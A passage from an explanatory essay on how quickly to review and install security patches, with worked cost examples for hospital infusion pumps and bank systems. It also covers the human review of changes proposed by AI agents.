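The regulator usually doesn't cause this delay, since the FDA generally doesn't ask for a new submission when a patch only improves security. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires makers of newer connected devices to release patches for critical flaws as soon as possible, outside their normal schedule. But the maker still has to write and validate the patch, and the requirement doesn't cover many older devices.

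The hospital then needs a time when nobody is using the device. Staff can't restart a ventilator while it is keeping a patient breathing. They can patch a scanner between appointments, but if the scanner fails to restart, the hospital has to cancel the rest of the day's scans.

Suppose a hospital has 600 infusion pumps with a serious flaw. The maker takes ten days to validate a patch, and the hospital takes one more to approve it. Technicians can update only the pumps that come back from the wards for cleaning, about 30 a day, so installation takes another 20 days. Removing the hospital's approval step would shorten this 31-day process by only one day. The hospital would save more time by keeping spare pumps, so that technicians could collect more of the pumps in use each day. An AI agent with no power to change the pumps' software could also help by tracking which ones are free.

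In the meantime, the hospital can make the flaw harder to reach. OSFI recommends that banks restrict access and separate parts of their networks when they can't patch immediately, and the same methods work for pumps. Inside Privacy explains that taking a system off the internet can change the deadline for fixing it under the US directive. But a pump cut off from the hospital's network may stop receiving new dose limits, so a clinician should approve the disconnection, as she would when isolating a ward during an attack.

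### When delay does more damage than the fault

The earlier cost test showed that a quick review of an urgent patch can be worthwhile when a slow one is not. How quick it has to be depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose attackers are already using a flaw in a bank's public website. Each day without the patch brings a 1% chance of a £5 million break-in, so waiting costs an average of £50,000 a day. The patch has a 2% chance of causing a £500,000 outage, and a reviewer would catch 60% of such faults, so the review prevents an average loss of £6,000.

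On these figures, and ignoring the cost of the reviewer's time, the review is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about three hours. A weekly board, with an average wait of three and a half days, would expose the bank to £175,000 of risk to prevent £6,000 of risk.

Suppose the same flaw is in an internal system that attackers can't easily reach, and the daily chance of a break-in is one in 100,000. Waiting costs £50 a day, so the bank could wait 120 days before the cost of the delay exceeded the benefit of the review. It should test this patch properly and install it with the next upgrade. Even patches with identical code can need different deadlines, so a single deadline for all security patches would be too late for some and unnecessarily early for others.

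These estimates will be rough, but the approver can often decide without precise ones. In the first case, she would make the same decision if the chance of a break-in were ten times lower, because a review of under an hour would still be better than waiting for a weekly meeting. A staged release that pauses for an hour after the first few servers would add only about £2,100 of risk.

The case for speed is weaker because many banks may install the same supplier's patch on the same day. If the patch is faulty, customers can't simply pay through another bank, and much of a country's payments could stop even though each bank acted sensibly by its own calculation. In its guidance, CMORG asks firms to plan for coordinated patching on this scale. The banks least exposed to the flaw being patched could wait a few hours and learn from the others.

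Most AI-initiated changes are not urgent. If a bank's agent proposes tidier code for calculating account fees, a day's delay does almost no harm. A long queue of such requests is a reason to have the agent propose fewer, rather than to review them faster.

Changes that protect people are harder to judge, because delay and error can both injure someone. If the lower sepsis threshold in the earlier example is better than the current one, each month of further study leaves about seven patients without a warning. The hospital should therefore set an end date before it starts the trial on one ward, and have the approvers ready to decide on that date instead of waiting another month for a committee to meet.
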